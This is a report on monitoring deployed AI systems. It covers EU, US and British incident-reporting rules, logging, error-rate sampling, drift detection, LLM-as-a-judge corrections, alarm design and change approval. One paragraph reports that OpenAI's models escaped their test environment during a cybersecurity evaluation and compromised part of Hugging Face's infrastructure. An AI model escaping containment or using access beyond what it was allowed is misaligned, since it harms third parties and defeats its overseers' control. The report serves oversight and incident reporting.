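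The tracker's reading fits the wording of Article 113, but the rest of the law supports the opposite reading. The rules that define a high-risk system are delayed, so it is hard to see whom Articles 72 and 73 could bind in the meantime. Article 111 also exempts systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. For machinery, which has its own safety law, the European Union says in the regulation's preamble that rules reflecting Articles 72 and 73 should apply by 2 August 2028, to match the start of the relevant high-risk rules. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* also gives the later dates for high-risk obligations, with no exception for monitoring or reporting.

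The more plausible reading is that Articles 72 and 73 have formally applied since August but do not yet bind anyone. A manufacturer that has a serious incident before the later dates should take legal advice, because a court could adopt the tracker's reading.

The exemption in Article 111 will still apply after those dates. If a lender starts using a credit-scoring system in October 2027, the system can stay outside the high-risk rules as long as its design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes. The exemption gives providers a reason not to redesign old systems, even when a redesign would make them safer. Providers also need to record every design change, since any one could bring a system under the high-risk rules.

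National authorities may not be ready either. When FPF checked in July 2026, only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had formally notified the Commission of their contact points for the Act, and three more had done so provisionally. Some providers will report to the Commission's AI Office instead, including most companies that build a high-risk system on their own general-purpose model.

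### EU duties already in force

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have had continuing duties since 2 August 2025. Foo (2025) reported in *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* that they must evaluate their models, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents to the Commission. The EU AI Act requires these reports "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice adds specific deadlines. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Developers then send an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

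OpenAI has already reported an incident to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Herbosch argues that the Act covered this incident but may not cover future ones. In November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

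The Cyber Resilience Act affects far more companies. It covers "products with digital elements", meaning most hardware and software sold in the EU, whether or not they contain AI. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. The law doesn't cover wrong answers from an AI system. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), from the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, sets out the steps. The manufacturer sends an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix if the problem is a vulnerability, or within a month of the fuller notification if it is an incident. A programming assistant that customers install on their computers would probably count as a product with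 digital elements, so its maker needs someone who can send the early warning even at weekends.

A new ban in the AI Act, in force since 2 December 2026, also requires continuing work from companies that offer image or video generators. It prohibits systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban also covers general-purpose generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The safeguards must prevent the output and correct misuse that the provider observes or hears about. A filter that passed its tests at launch may therefore not be enough once users find a way around it.

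### Banks, medical devices and federal agencies in the United States

The United States has no general law on AI, so duties depend on the industry and the state.

From 2011 until April 2026, the main reference for banks was SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve then replaced it with non-binding guidance that ties monitoring to a model's importance. The new guidance sets no deadline for reporting failures, and it covers a bank's credit-scoring model but not its AI chat assistant. Examiners can still object if a bank operates the assistant unsafely.

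The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires medical device manufacturers to report within 30 calendar days when a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to do so if it happened again. The limit falls to 5 working days if the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Hospitals have 10 working days to report a death to the FDA and the manufacturer, or a serious injury to the manufacturer.

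These rules work better for an infusion pump that stops than for a model that misses patients without anyone noticing. The FDA has no general rule on how often a manufacturer must measure a model's accuracy, although it can set conditions for a particular device. It can also approve a plan for changes in advance, which lets the manufacturer retrain a model within agreed limits. US law exempts certain hospital software whose recommendations doctors can check for themselves, so the hospital's own checks on that software may be the only ones.

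Federal agencies must follow M-25-21, a 2025 memo from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. It applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put minimum practices in place, including tests before launch, an impact assessment, human oversight and continuing monitoring. They must monitor for harmful effects and for changes in the system, its data or how the agency uses it. An agency that can't comply must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The memo doesn't directly bind contractors, but an agency may need their help to comply and can require it in the contract.

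### Vehicles and frontier developers in the United States

Makers and operators of automated vehicles have to report crashes to NHTSA under an order the agency issued in 2021 and revised in 2025. They have five days to report a serious crash, such as one that kills someone or puts someone in hospital, if the automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. They report less serious crashes of driverless vehicles monthly. The order covers only crashes, so it would not have required Waymo to report that its taxis were passing stopped school buses. Under separate rules, a manufacturer has five working days to notify NHTSA once it decides that its vehicles have a safety defect.

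Three US states have laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, and to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines an incident narrowly, to include a death or injury that results from the theft of a model or from a developer's loss of control over it, but not a chatbot's wrong answer about a refund.

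New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Illinois's similar law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. A company that only uses one of these developers' models has no duties under the three laws.

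### Medical devices in Great Britain

Great Britain tightened its rules for medical devices, including software that qualifies as a device, on 16 June 2025. Manufacturers must keep monitoring each device for as long as it is in use. They have 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if it involves a death or an unexpected serious decline in someone's health, and 2 if there is a serious threat to public health. Article 73 of the EU AI Act sets the same limits, but the British ones already apply. Manufacturers of higher-risk devices must also update a safety report at least once a year.

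### What the law leaves open

Most customer-service chatbots are not high-risk under the EU AI Act. The European Commission lists chatbots among the systems with transparency duties, so the provider must make sure people know they are dealing with AI. That duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Systems with neither high-risk uses nor transparency duties have no specific obligations. When the Commission proposed the Act, these were estimated to make up 85% of all AI systems. Classification depends on how a system is used rather than on its technology, so a chatbot that starts to decide who qualifies for a public benefit may well become high-risk.

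The retailer with 20,000 support conversations a day therefore probably has no legal duty to monitor its assistant's accuracy, but other laws still apply to the consequences of its mistakes. The rulings against Air Canada and Aesthetify rested on ordinary law about misleading statements. If an assistant leaks customers' personal data, EU data protection law requires the company to notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

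Even where monitoring is compulsory, few rules specify how often to do it. Article 72 gives no interval, Article 26 refers to the provider's instructions, and the US banking guidance leaves the choice to the bank. This flexibility is reasonable because systems differ so much, but it also lets a provider plan yearly checks and argue that this complies. An organisation still has to work out how long it can let a fault last, and use the legal deadlines to decide who must be available to send a report.

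| Regime | Who is bound | What they must watch | What they must report, and how fast | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Experience from the system's use | Serious incidents: 2, 10 or 15 days | Disputed; probably binding from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Operation, following the provider's instructions | Serious incidents: immediately (24 hours in the draft guidance) | No; same two dates |
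| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Model developers | Serious risks from the model | Serious incidents: without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code | Yes |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of products with digital elements | Security | Exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents: 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report | Yes, for reporting |
| US banking guidance | Banks, but not as a binding rule | Models, according to their importance | No deadline | Yes; excludes generative AI and agents |
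| FDA device reporting | Manufacturers and hospitals | Deaths, serious injuries and, for manufacturers, malfunctions | Manufacturers: 30 calendar or 5 working days; hospitals: 10 working days | Yes |
| OMB M-25-21 | US federal agencies | Performance and harmful effects of high-impact AI | No general incident deadline | Yes |
| NHTSA crash order | Makers and operators of automated vehicles | Crashes | Serious crashes: 5 days; less serious driverless crashes: monthly | Yes |
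| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Catastrophic risks | Critical safety incidents: 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Severe risks from their models | Critical safety incidents: 72 hours | No; 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Severe risks, with annual independent audits from 2028 | Similar to the other two state laws | No; start of 2027 |
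| Medical device rules in Great Britain | Manufacturers, including software makers | Safety and performance throughout the device's life | Serious incidents: 2, 10 or 15 days | Yes |

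## What to record, measure and set alarms on

A monitoring set-up needs logs that allow someone to reconstruct a decision, a baseline, measures of quality and harm, human review of random samples, alarms, and a named person responsible for each alarm. They are easiest to build in that order. Most of the worked examples below use the retailer whose support assistant handles 20,000 conversations a day and normally gives a wrong answer in 0.5% of them.

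### Logs that explain a decision

Suppose a customer complains that a retailer's assistant promised a 30-day returns period when the rule is 14 days. The assistant may have invented the figure or copied it from an outdated help page. These faults need different fixes, and to tell them apart the retailer needs a record of what the help page contained that day as well as the transcript.

| What to log | What it helps to establish |
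|---|---|
| Time, and an ID that every component records | Which records belong together |
| The customer's messages and the exact reply | What the customer saw |
| Documents and account data the system retrieved | Whether it had the right information |
| Versions of the model, instructions, filters and help pages | What had changed since the last good answer |
| Each tool call and its result | Whether a refund or booking went through |
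| The server or supplier region that handled the request | Whether a fault affects only part of the traffic |
| What staff did with the output | Whether anyone approved or corrected it |
| Later complaints and repeat contacts | Whether the answer did harm |

The log needs to include the exact reply because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. Each record needs only a short identifier for the versions if the retailer also keeps a copy of every version. The shared ID matters because the parts of a system often keep separate logs, which Rao and colleagues list as a barrier to monitoring.

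Logs should also cover decisions not to act. A hospital that records only the warnings its sepsis model issues has no record of the scores the model gave to patients it failed to flag. Logging can fail unnoticed, so it helps to compare the log with an independent count. If the model supplier's invoice lists 600,000 requests and the log contains 570,000, 5% of the records are missing. A good test of the logging is to pick an old decision at random and ask someone who did not build the system to explain it from the logs.

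### Privacy and retention

Detailed logs make faults easier to investigate, but they make a leak more harmful, because customers mention their addresses, illnesses and money troubles even when the assistant hasn't asked.

An organisation should keep the full text for at least as long as problems usually take to surface. Jake Moffatt sent Air Canada the screenshot of its chatbot's answer 86 days after the conversation. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had no record to check the screenshot against. The retailer might keep full conversations for six months, then delete the text and the customer's identity but keep the versions, scores and types of error to compare with later years. It should keep records related to an incident until the investigation and any legal claim are over. Replacing names with codes reduces the risk of identifying someone, but times and details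 of activity can still reveal who they are.

Access rules involve a similar trade-off. Anthropic restricts when its engineers can read conversations that users have not submitted as feedback. In its September 2025 postmortem, the company wrote that these controls protected users but kept engineers from examining the conversations they needed to find three faults. An organisation can prepare by letting two people jointly approve a few days' access to a limited set of conversations, and by recording who reads what.

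Routine review affects a small share of customers. If the retailer's staff read 100 of the 20,000 conversations each day, a customer who writes ten times a year has about a 5% chance of having any of those conversations read. The retailer should still tell customers that staff read some conversations.

### A baseline

An alarm needs a normal level to compare with, and Rao and colleagues report that practitioners often lack one. The retailer can estimate its normal error rate by having staff review random conversations during the first four weeks after launch. If they read 2,000 and find 10 wrong answers, the estimate is 0.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24% to 0.92%. Calculations that treat 0.5% as exact are a little optimistic until more reviews narrow that range.

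The baseline should stay fixed until someone deliberately changes it. If the retailer compared each week only with the previous one, its error rate could rise by 0.1 percentage points a week and double in five weeks without any week looking unusual. Where demand is seasonal, comparing December with the previous December also makes sense.

Software can provide a second baseline by asking the live assistant the same 200 questions, with known answers, every hour. If the score falls, something in the system has probably changed. If the score holds but reviewers find more errors in real conversations, it's more likely that customers are asking different questions or that the right answers have changed. Someone has to update the set whenever a policy changes, or the software will mark correct answers wrong.

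Organisations must also put the questions to the version that customers use. When Anthropic investigated the complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026, two unrelated experiments, one of them internal only, made it hard to reproduce the bug that deleted earlier reasoning. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It has since said that more of its staff will use the exact public version.

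### Measures of quality and harm

An average error rate gives a wrong opening time the same weight as a leaked address, so it is better to sort errors by severity. For minor errors, the rate is enough. For costly ones, such as wrongful refunds, the retailer should also add up the money lost. A serious error, such as disclosing one customer's data to another, needs an investigation even if it happens only once.

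Some measures make sense only in pairs, such as wrongful refunds and wrongful refusals, or the resolution rate and repeat contacts. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops raised Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people are under pressure to improve it. A manager whose bonus depends on the resolution rate should not decide what counts as a resolved conversation.

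Overall figures can also hide poor results for one group. If 5% of the retailer's customers write in Polish and their error rate rises from 0.5% to 6.5%, the overall rate rises only from 0.5% to 0.8%. Separate figures for each language, product line and channel make such a fault much easier to find.

Software can count failed tool calls, repeat contacts and requests for a human agent without anyone reading a conversation. Customer surveys are less useful for measuring rates. One workshop participant warned that people ignore automatic surveys, or that only unhappy customers reply. Staff can still use surveys to find individual conversations they would otherwise have missed.

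### How many conversations to review

None of these counts shows how many answers are wrong, so people have to read a sample of conversations. The sample must be random, with every conversation equally likely to be chosen, including those at night and those the customer abandoned. If staff choose conversations that look interesting, they will find more problems but won't learn how common the problems are.

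The formula for launch tests, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, also applies to these reviews. With an error rate of 1%, the chance of finding at least one error in 300 reviews is 95% if reviewers recognise every error they read, and 88% if they recognise only 70% of them.

Finding one error is much easier than establishing that the rate has gone up. Suppose a fault raises the retailer's error rate from *p*₀ = 0.5% to *p*₁ = 1.5%. The usual approximation for the number of reviews needed to detect this is

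*n* ≈ [(1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

The factor 1.645 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fault. The result is about 480 reviews, or five days at 100 a day.

The formula treats the number of errors as continuous, but reviewers count whole errors, so the exact binomial calculation gives a slightly less favourable result. With 500 reviews, the retailer can set the alarm at six errors, which gives a 4.2% chance of a false alarm and a 76% chance of catching the fault. Setting it at five errors would raise the chance of a false alarm to 11%. For an 80% chance of catching the fault with the chance of a false alarm still below 5%, the retailer needs about 600 reviews and an alarm at seven errors.

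The alarm can go off as soon as reviewers find the sixth error, without waiting for the five-day block to end. If a severe fault makes 10% of answers wrong, reviewers have a 94% chance of finding six errors on the first day. The smaller fault takes longer to detect, and if it begins partway through a block, it may not set off the alarm until the end of the next one, nearly ten days later.

That is too slow for the retailer, which must find and stop a fault within five days to limit the loss to $30,000. If it reviews 250 conversations a day, a block takes two days, and a fault should usually show within four days. But a year then contains more than twice as many blocks, so false alarms rise from about three a year to seven or eight. At two minutes per conversation, the reviews also take more than eight hours a day.

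A random sample contains few conversations of any rare kind. If 2% of the retailer's conversations are about food allergens, a sample of 100 would include about two of them, although errors in them could be the most dangerous. The retailer can review extra allergen conversations, as long as it weights each group's error rate by its share of all conversations. If reviewers find a 6% error rate among allergen conversations and 0.5% among the rest, the overall rate is 0.02 × 6% + 0.98 × 0.5%, or about 0.6%. Pooling all the reviews without weighting would give a figure that is too high.

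### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

Anthropic's postmortem describes three overlapping faults that made its Claude models worse in August and September 2025. Larger samples would have helped Anthropic only a little with these faults.

| Fault | Dates | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| The system sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs | Began on 5 August; Anthropic released a fix on 4 September | 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour |
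| A wrong setting occasionally produced text that did not belong, such as Thai or Chinese characters in English replies | 25 August to 2 September | Sonnet 4 throughout, and Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August; no share published |
| A bug in the software that prepares the model for its chips sometimes discarded the most likely next word | Began on 25 or 26 August; Anthropic undid the change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4; no share published |

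The fix for the first fault reached all of Anthropic's own services by 16 September, six weeks after the fault began. About 30% of people using Claude Code in that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. A fault in 0.8% of requests can affect that many users because someone who sends 45 requests has a 30% chance of encountering it. In this case, once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, their follow-up requests were likely to go there too, so some people had a bad experience while others saw nothing wrong.

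Anthropic ran standard benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, had its engineers make spot checks, and released changes to a small group first. It concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, whose scores vary even when nothing has changed. If a score typically varies by 2 points from one run to the next, a single run can't reveal a drop of 1 point. Averaging 16 runs cuts the variation to half a point but takes 16 times as much computation.

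Anthropic also had no clear way to connect complaints with its own changes. Negative reports rose sharply on 29 August, the day of the change that sent more traffic to the wrong servers, but Anthropic did not immediately link the two because the change looked routine. The symptoms also differed between platforms, which made it harder to identify a cause.

Logging which server handled each request, and comparing answer quality between servers, can make a fault like the first one far easier to find. Suppose 2% of answers are normally bad, but 22% are bad on the wrong servers. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall rate rises only to 2.16%, and reviewers would need to check about 49,000 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. If they looked separately at answers from the affected servers, they would need only 13 for the same chance. A deployer usually can't see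 which of its supplier's servers it is using, but it can compare its own software versions and regions in the same way.

The second fault was the easiest to check for automatically, since a simple rule can catch Thai characters in an English conversation. Anthropic has added such a test to its release process. It also said it had developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and would run quality evaluations continuously on the live service.

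### Changes in what customers ask

A common measure of change in the inputs is the population stability index (PSI). It divides inputs into groups and compares each group's current share *a* with its baseline share *e*:

PSI = Σ (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a*/*e*)

| Subject of the question | Baseline share | Current share | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Returns | 30% | 30% | 0 |
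| Products | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |

The total is about 0.06, well below 0.2, a common threshold for an alarm.

The index measures how much the mix has changed, which may have little to do with accuracy. If the assistant answers 96% of delivery questions correctly, 94% of those about returns and 98% of those about products, this shift raises its overall accuracy from 95.8% to 96.0%. If it instead answers only 80% of product questions correctly, the same shift lowers overall accuracy from 92.2% to 90.6%. The index is the same in both cases, and concept drift alone would leave it at zero. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, notes that shifts found by comparing data distributions don't always affect performance. A high index is therefore a reason to review more conversations from the groups that have grown.

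*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that tries to separate harmful shifts in data from harmless ones. It makes many slight variations of a model's final layer, measures how often they disagree with the model's own predictions, and raises an alarm if the disagreement is higher than almost any seen on familiar data. The researchers tested it on a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will die within 14 days. When they trained the model on records from before 2018 and applied it to later ones, its performance hardly fell and the method raised few alarms. When they trained it on patients aged 18 to 52 and applied it to a group that included older patients, performance dropped clearly and the method detected the drop.

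The method is less dependable with small samples. Given 50 unlabelled cases, it detected 99% of harmful shifts in images of lymph node tissue but only 69% in heart disease data, where results varied greatly from run to run. It also requires access to the model's internals, so a deployer that rents a language model can't use it on that model.

Sample size also matters for the simpler index. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, ran five drift detectors on census data for 30 simulated days in which nothing had changed, so every alarm was false. With a threshold of 0.2, the PSI gave these results:

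| Cases per day | Days with a false alarm, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 30 |
| 100 | 29 |
| 150 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 |
| 250 | 0.4 |
| 300 or more | 0 |

Chance alone causes many of these alarms. With ten groups and *n* cases, random variation produces an average index of roughly 9/*n*. At 50 cases that is already 0.18, and a model with 14 inputs has 14 chances a day to exceed the threshold. A small organisation can avoid most of these alarms by using fewer groups or comparing whole weeks.

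A detector that raises few alarms may be missing real shifts. In Singh's tests, maximum mean discrepancy raised almost no false alarms but missed nearly every real shift. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the distribution of one input at two times, did best overall and detected up to 90% of the largest shifts. These tests used one dataset and artificially changed only one input, people's ages, so an organisation should try a detector on its own past data before relying on it.

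### Changes in a supplier's model

Another cheap check can reveal that a supplier has changed its model. It sends the model a single letter every hour and records the probabilities of the possible next words. Chauvin and colleagues used this method to find 37 suspected changes. At GPT-4.1 prices it costs about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 to $332 for two older methods. But only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many suppliers' models, returned those probabilities.

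*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do without them. The method uses short inputs for which the model rates two next words as almost equally likely. With the model's randomness set to its minimum, the answer still alternates between the two words, and even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie. The researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. In one case, confirmed by the supplier's public change log, the supplier had redirected requests to an entirely different model. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per endpoint a year on average.

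Both methods are useful because they prompt the deployer to rerun its fixed questions straight away. Neither measures whether the change made the answers better or worse.

### When outcomes arrive months later

A lender may not know for a year whether its credit-scoring model was right about a borrower, but it can get an earlier warning by comparing new loans with older ones at the same age. Suppose that 1% of loans normally default within three months. If 2% of this spring's loans do, the lender has a warning nine months before the full results. It needs about 800 loans to tell 2% from 1% with the same error limits as before. The default rate across all loans would be misleading, because a fast-growing lender has many new loans that have not yet had time to default.

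The lender can also track missed first payments and have experienced staff assess a random sample of applications without seeing the model's score. These early signs can become unreliable. For example, a new option to postpone the first payment would make missed first payments rarer without making borrowers more likely to repay. Once the final outcomes are known, the lender should check how well the early signs predicted them.

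Organisations never learn some outcomes. A lender doesn't find out whether the people it rejected would have repaid, and a hospital doesn't find out what would have happened to a patient without the warning that saved them. Expert review of a sample of rejected applications is one of the few checks available to the lender.

### Having another model do the reviewing

Staff who read 100 of 20,000 conversations leave 99.5% unread. A second language model can read all 20,000 and flag the answers that look wrong, a practice known as "LLM-as-a-judge". It will miss some wrong answers and flag some right ones, so the share it flags is not the error rate.

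Two numbers describe these mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of wrong answers the judge flags, and specificity is the share of right answers it passes. The flagged rate is then

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, dates from 1978 and comes from medical screening. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models. If a judge with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity flags 3% of answers, the true error rate is 0.01/0.78, or about 1.3%. In 10,000 conversations, about 128 answers would be wrong. The judge would flag about 102 of them along with about 197 correct ones, so about two-thirds of its flags would be false.

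When errors are rare, the result depends heavily on the specificity. If the specificity were 97.5% instead of 98%, the same 3% would imply a true error rate of 0.6%, and at 98.5% it would imply 1.9%. To know the specificity to within half a percentage point, people would have to check about 3,000 correct answers. If they reviewed 3,000 random answers instead, they would know the error rate to within about 0.4 points and would not need the judge. The judge saves work only if the retailer can reuse the measured sensitivity and specificity for many months, but these may change when the retailer sells new products or the supplier updates the judge model.

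Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. In one of their examples, about 200 human-checked answers are enough for an interval less than 10 percentage points wide. That may be enough to compare two models on a difficult test, but it is far too imprecise to distinguish an error rate of 0.5% from 1.5%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is so poor that its sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. If they add up to 1.05, a one-point change in the flagged rate changes the estimate by 20 points.

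A judge can also detect faults without anyone finding out. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an assistant that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of test conversations, people found nine recurring problems, of which the automated check had caught two. In a batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 defects, none of which the check had flagged. When the check flags nothing, the Rogan–Gladen formula estimates a defect rate of zero or less, whatever the true rate.

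The judge had written a note about a possible bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Most of the notes concerned the contents of the customer's basket or the order confirmation step, but the judge could only score intent, personalisation and brand voice, so it recorded 113 of 114 such problems under brand voice. The check that could block a release used none of these scores, only crashes and a few fixed rules. The researchers work for the company behind the assistant, and their simulated conversations deliberately included many difficult cases, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. Any organisation can look for the same missing connection between the judge and the release check in its own system.

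Human reviewers missed things too. Two people independently read the same 80 conversations. One marked 15 as defective and the other marked nine, including eight of the same ones. Most of the disagreements were real defects that one of them had overlooked. Having a second person repeat some of the reviews is worthwhile, if only to estimate how many defects the first one misses.

The retailer could sensibly have the judge search all conversations for serious errors, have staff confirm the errors it finds, and calculate the error rate from the random sample that people review. That sample should include conversations the judge did not flag, because reviewing them is the only way to learn what it misses.

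### Alarms and the people who answer them

Each new check adds false alarms. If the retailer runs 50 checks a day and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, it will get about 180 a year, with at least one on 40% of days.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more faults. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of checks, here 1% by 50, which leaves fewer than four false alarms a year. But if a fault moves a measure by three times its usual day-to-day variation, the original threshold would catch it on 75% of days and the stricter one on only 29%. Another option is to keep the original threshold and require two alarms in a row from the same check. This leaves about two false alarms a year if the random variation on one day is independent of the next, but it delays every real alarm by at least a day. That delay is acceptable for a daily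 check on accuracy but usually too long for a check on payments.

It also helps to wake people only for faults that can't wait until morning. The retailer's plan might look like this:

| Check | What sets off the alarm | Who responds, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds, continuously | Three times the usual amount in an hour | Person on call, at once |
| Serious errors, case by case | One likely case, such as a leaked address | Person on call, at once |
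| Fixed questions, hourly | Score below the limit twice in a row | Person on call, at once |
| Random reviews, in blocks of 500 | The sixth wrong answer | Head of quality, the same day |
| Log compared with the supplier's count, daily | More than 1% of records missing | Engineer, the next working day |
| Mix of questions, weekly | PSI above 0.2 | Head of quality, at the weekly review |

Each row in the real plan should name a person and a deputy, because if an alarm goes to a whole team, everyone may assume someone else is handling it. The row should also state what that person may do without asking, such as switching off refunds. One participant in Rao and colleagues' workshops said it was unclear what the plan is once someone detects an anomaly. The Australian Government's technical standard, in *Monitor*, counts intervention and incident response as parts of effective monitoring, alongside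 measurement.

A check that has stopped running produces no alarms, so it looks the same as one that has found no problems. Each check should therefore send a short confirmation when it finishes, and a missing confirmation should set off an alarm. Every few months, someone can also put six known wrong answers into the review queue without warning the reviewers, and see whether the head of quality hears about them that day.

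## Checking retraining, supplier updates and other changes

When an alarm shows that a system's answers have got worse, the operator may retrain the model, rewrite an instruction or move to a newer version. Changes like these also cause many such faults, as they did with Claude Code in spring 2026. A change to a live system therefore needs someone responsible for it and evidence that the new version is better than the current one.

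### Who may change a live system

More people can usually change an AI system than its owner realises. At the retailer with 20,000 support conversations a day, engineers can change the software, any employee who can edit the help pages can change what the assistant reads, and the supplier can change the model. The owner should list these routes and close the ones nobody needs. A second person should approve any change made through the remaining routes, except an emergency shutdown or rollback by the person on call.

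The approver should decide what the change has to achieve before seeing any results, because a team that has spent two months on a new version will be tempted to accept whatever score it gets. *AI Application Operations* (Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues, 2026) recommends such thresholds at every stage from trial to full release. Its framework draws on workshops and interviews with organisations such as Volvo and the Swedish Tax Agency, and does not measure how well the approach works.

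The retailer's rules might look like this:

| Change | Who approves it | What they need to see first |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected wording on a help page | Owner of the page | Correct answers to the fixed questions on that subject |
| New returns policy | Head of quality | Updated right answers in the test set, and a pass on all of it |
| New instruction to the assistant | Head of quality | A pass on the whole test set, then a trial on a small share of traffic |
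| New or retrained model | Head of quality and lead engineer | All the release steps described below |
| New tool, such as one that issues refunds | Senior manager | All the release steps, and a security test of what the tool can do |
| Emergency shutdown or rollback | Person on call | Nothing, but a written explanation the next day |

### Retraining on a schedule, on an alarm or after diagnosis

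Organisations that train their own models, such as fraud filters and demand forecasts, have to decide when to retrain them. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) distinguishes periodic retraining, which follows a fixed timetable, from informed retraining, which begins when software detects drift. An organisation can also wait to retrain until someone has found out why the model got worse. Besides the computing costs of retraining, *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) points out that deploying a new model generally brings extra risk, which the organisation has to weigh against the errors of the old one.

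Retraining on a schedule is easy to plan for and doesn't depend on a detector, but it can be late, and it retrains models that were working well. Retraining after an alarm can be faster and avoid needless work, if the alarm goes off at the right time. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared the two in 3,933 simulated runs, using artificial data and real records of network attacks and loan defaults. Each policy could retrain the model at most 5, 10 or 20 times. One alarm went off when the recent error rate passed a threshold. The other used ADWIN, a statistical test for changes in the error rate. The table gives average accuracy on the artificial data after drift began, for models that stayed fixed between retrainings.

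| Policy | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error-rate threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| No retraining | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Scheduled retraining did clearly better than the alarms under abrupt and gradual drift. The alarms did slightly better when the data switched back and forth between two patterns, but that difference could be due to chance. The threshold alarm did badly because it reacted to random variation. When new models took effect quickly, it used up all its retrainings before the drift began. ADWIN retrained too rarely, using only 30% of its allowance under gradual drift.

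An organisation that can retrain as often as it likes would not run out of retrainings, so the schedule's advantage may be smaller in practice. The simulations also used a simple linear model and assumed that the right answer arrived immediately after each prediction. Dasari expects late answers to make alarms even less useful. But *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) reports that, with late answers, a cautious trigger that learns when retraining is worthwhile did better than a fixed schedule with the same number of retrainings. In *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025), retraining only when software detected drift gave about the same accuracy as retraining in every period. An alarm can therefore match or beat a schedule if it is well designed, but it can do much worse if it is poorly set, so the organisation should test it on past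 data before using it.

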